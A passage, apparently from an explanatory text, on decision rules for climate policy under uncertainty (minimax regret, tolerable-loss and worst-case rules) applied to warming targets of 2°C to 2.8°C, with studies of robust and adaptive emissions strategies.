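| Bilal and Känzig (22% per degree) | 30.8% | 22.6% | 15.2% |

One rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice would have been. If the government considers only the first three estimates, the greatest regret is 1.8 points of income for 2.8°C, 0.4 for 2.4°C and 1.4 for 2°C, so it should choose 2.4°C. If it adds the fourth estimate, the greatest regrets become 15.6, 7.4 and 1.4, and it should choose 2°C.

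Another rule is to choose a policy whose losses are tolerable under every estimate. If the government will accept a loss of up to 7 percent, both 2.4°C and 2°C qualify on the first three estimates. With all four, no choice qualifies until the government accepts a loss of more than 15 percent, and 2°C is the first to qualify. A third rule is to choose the policy with the least bad worst case, which here is always 2°C.

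These rules avoid the need to agree on probabilities, but they make the result depend on which models are included. A single extreme estimate can decide the result, even if everyone thinks it is very unlikely. Adding a model in which strict climate policy causes a depression could reverse the answer. Rough probabilities are therefore still useful. If the only models considered are the 2023 version of DICE and Bilal and Känzig's, limiting warming to 2°C gives the lowest average loss once the chance that Bilal and Känzig are right exceeds about one in ten.

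Researchers have applied such rules to fuller models. In 2015 Laurent Drouet, Valentina Bosetti and Massimo Tavoni ranked limits on total emissions using the IPCC's ranges for costs, warming and damage. Limits consistent with 2°C ranked best under some decision rules but not under the standard one, which averages welfare over the probabilities. The choice of rule mattered as much as the discount rate. In 2019 Frederick van der Ploeg and Armon Rezai studied what a government should do if it thinks people who deny that emissions warm the planet might be right. A one in ten chance that the deniers are right lowered the best carbon price only slightly, and the rules based on regret and on the worst case also favoured pricing carbon.

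A government can also plan to adjust its emissions cuts as it learns more. In 1996 Lempert, Michael Schlesinger and Steven Bankes compared two fixed plans, a slow start and immediate strict cuts, with a strategy that begins with moderate cuts and then speeds up or slows down as evidence on damage and costs comes in. The adaptive strategy did well over a wider range of futures than either fixed plan. Adjustment works best in response to costs, which governments learn about within years. Evidence on damage comes more slowly and may arrive too late to prevent the worst of it.
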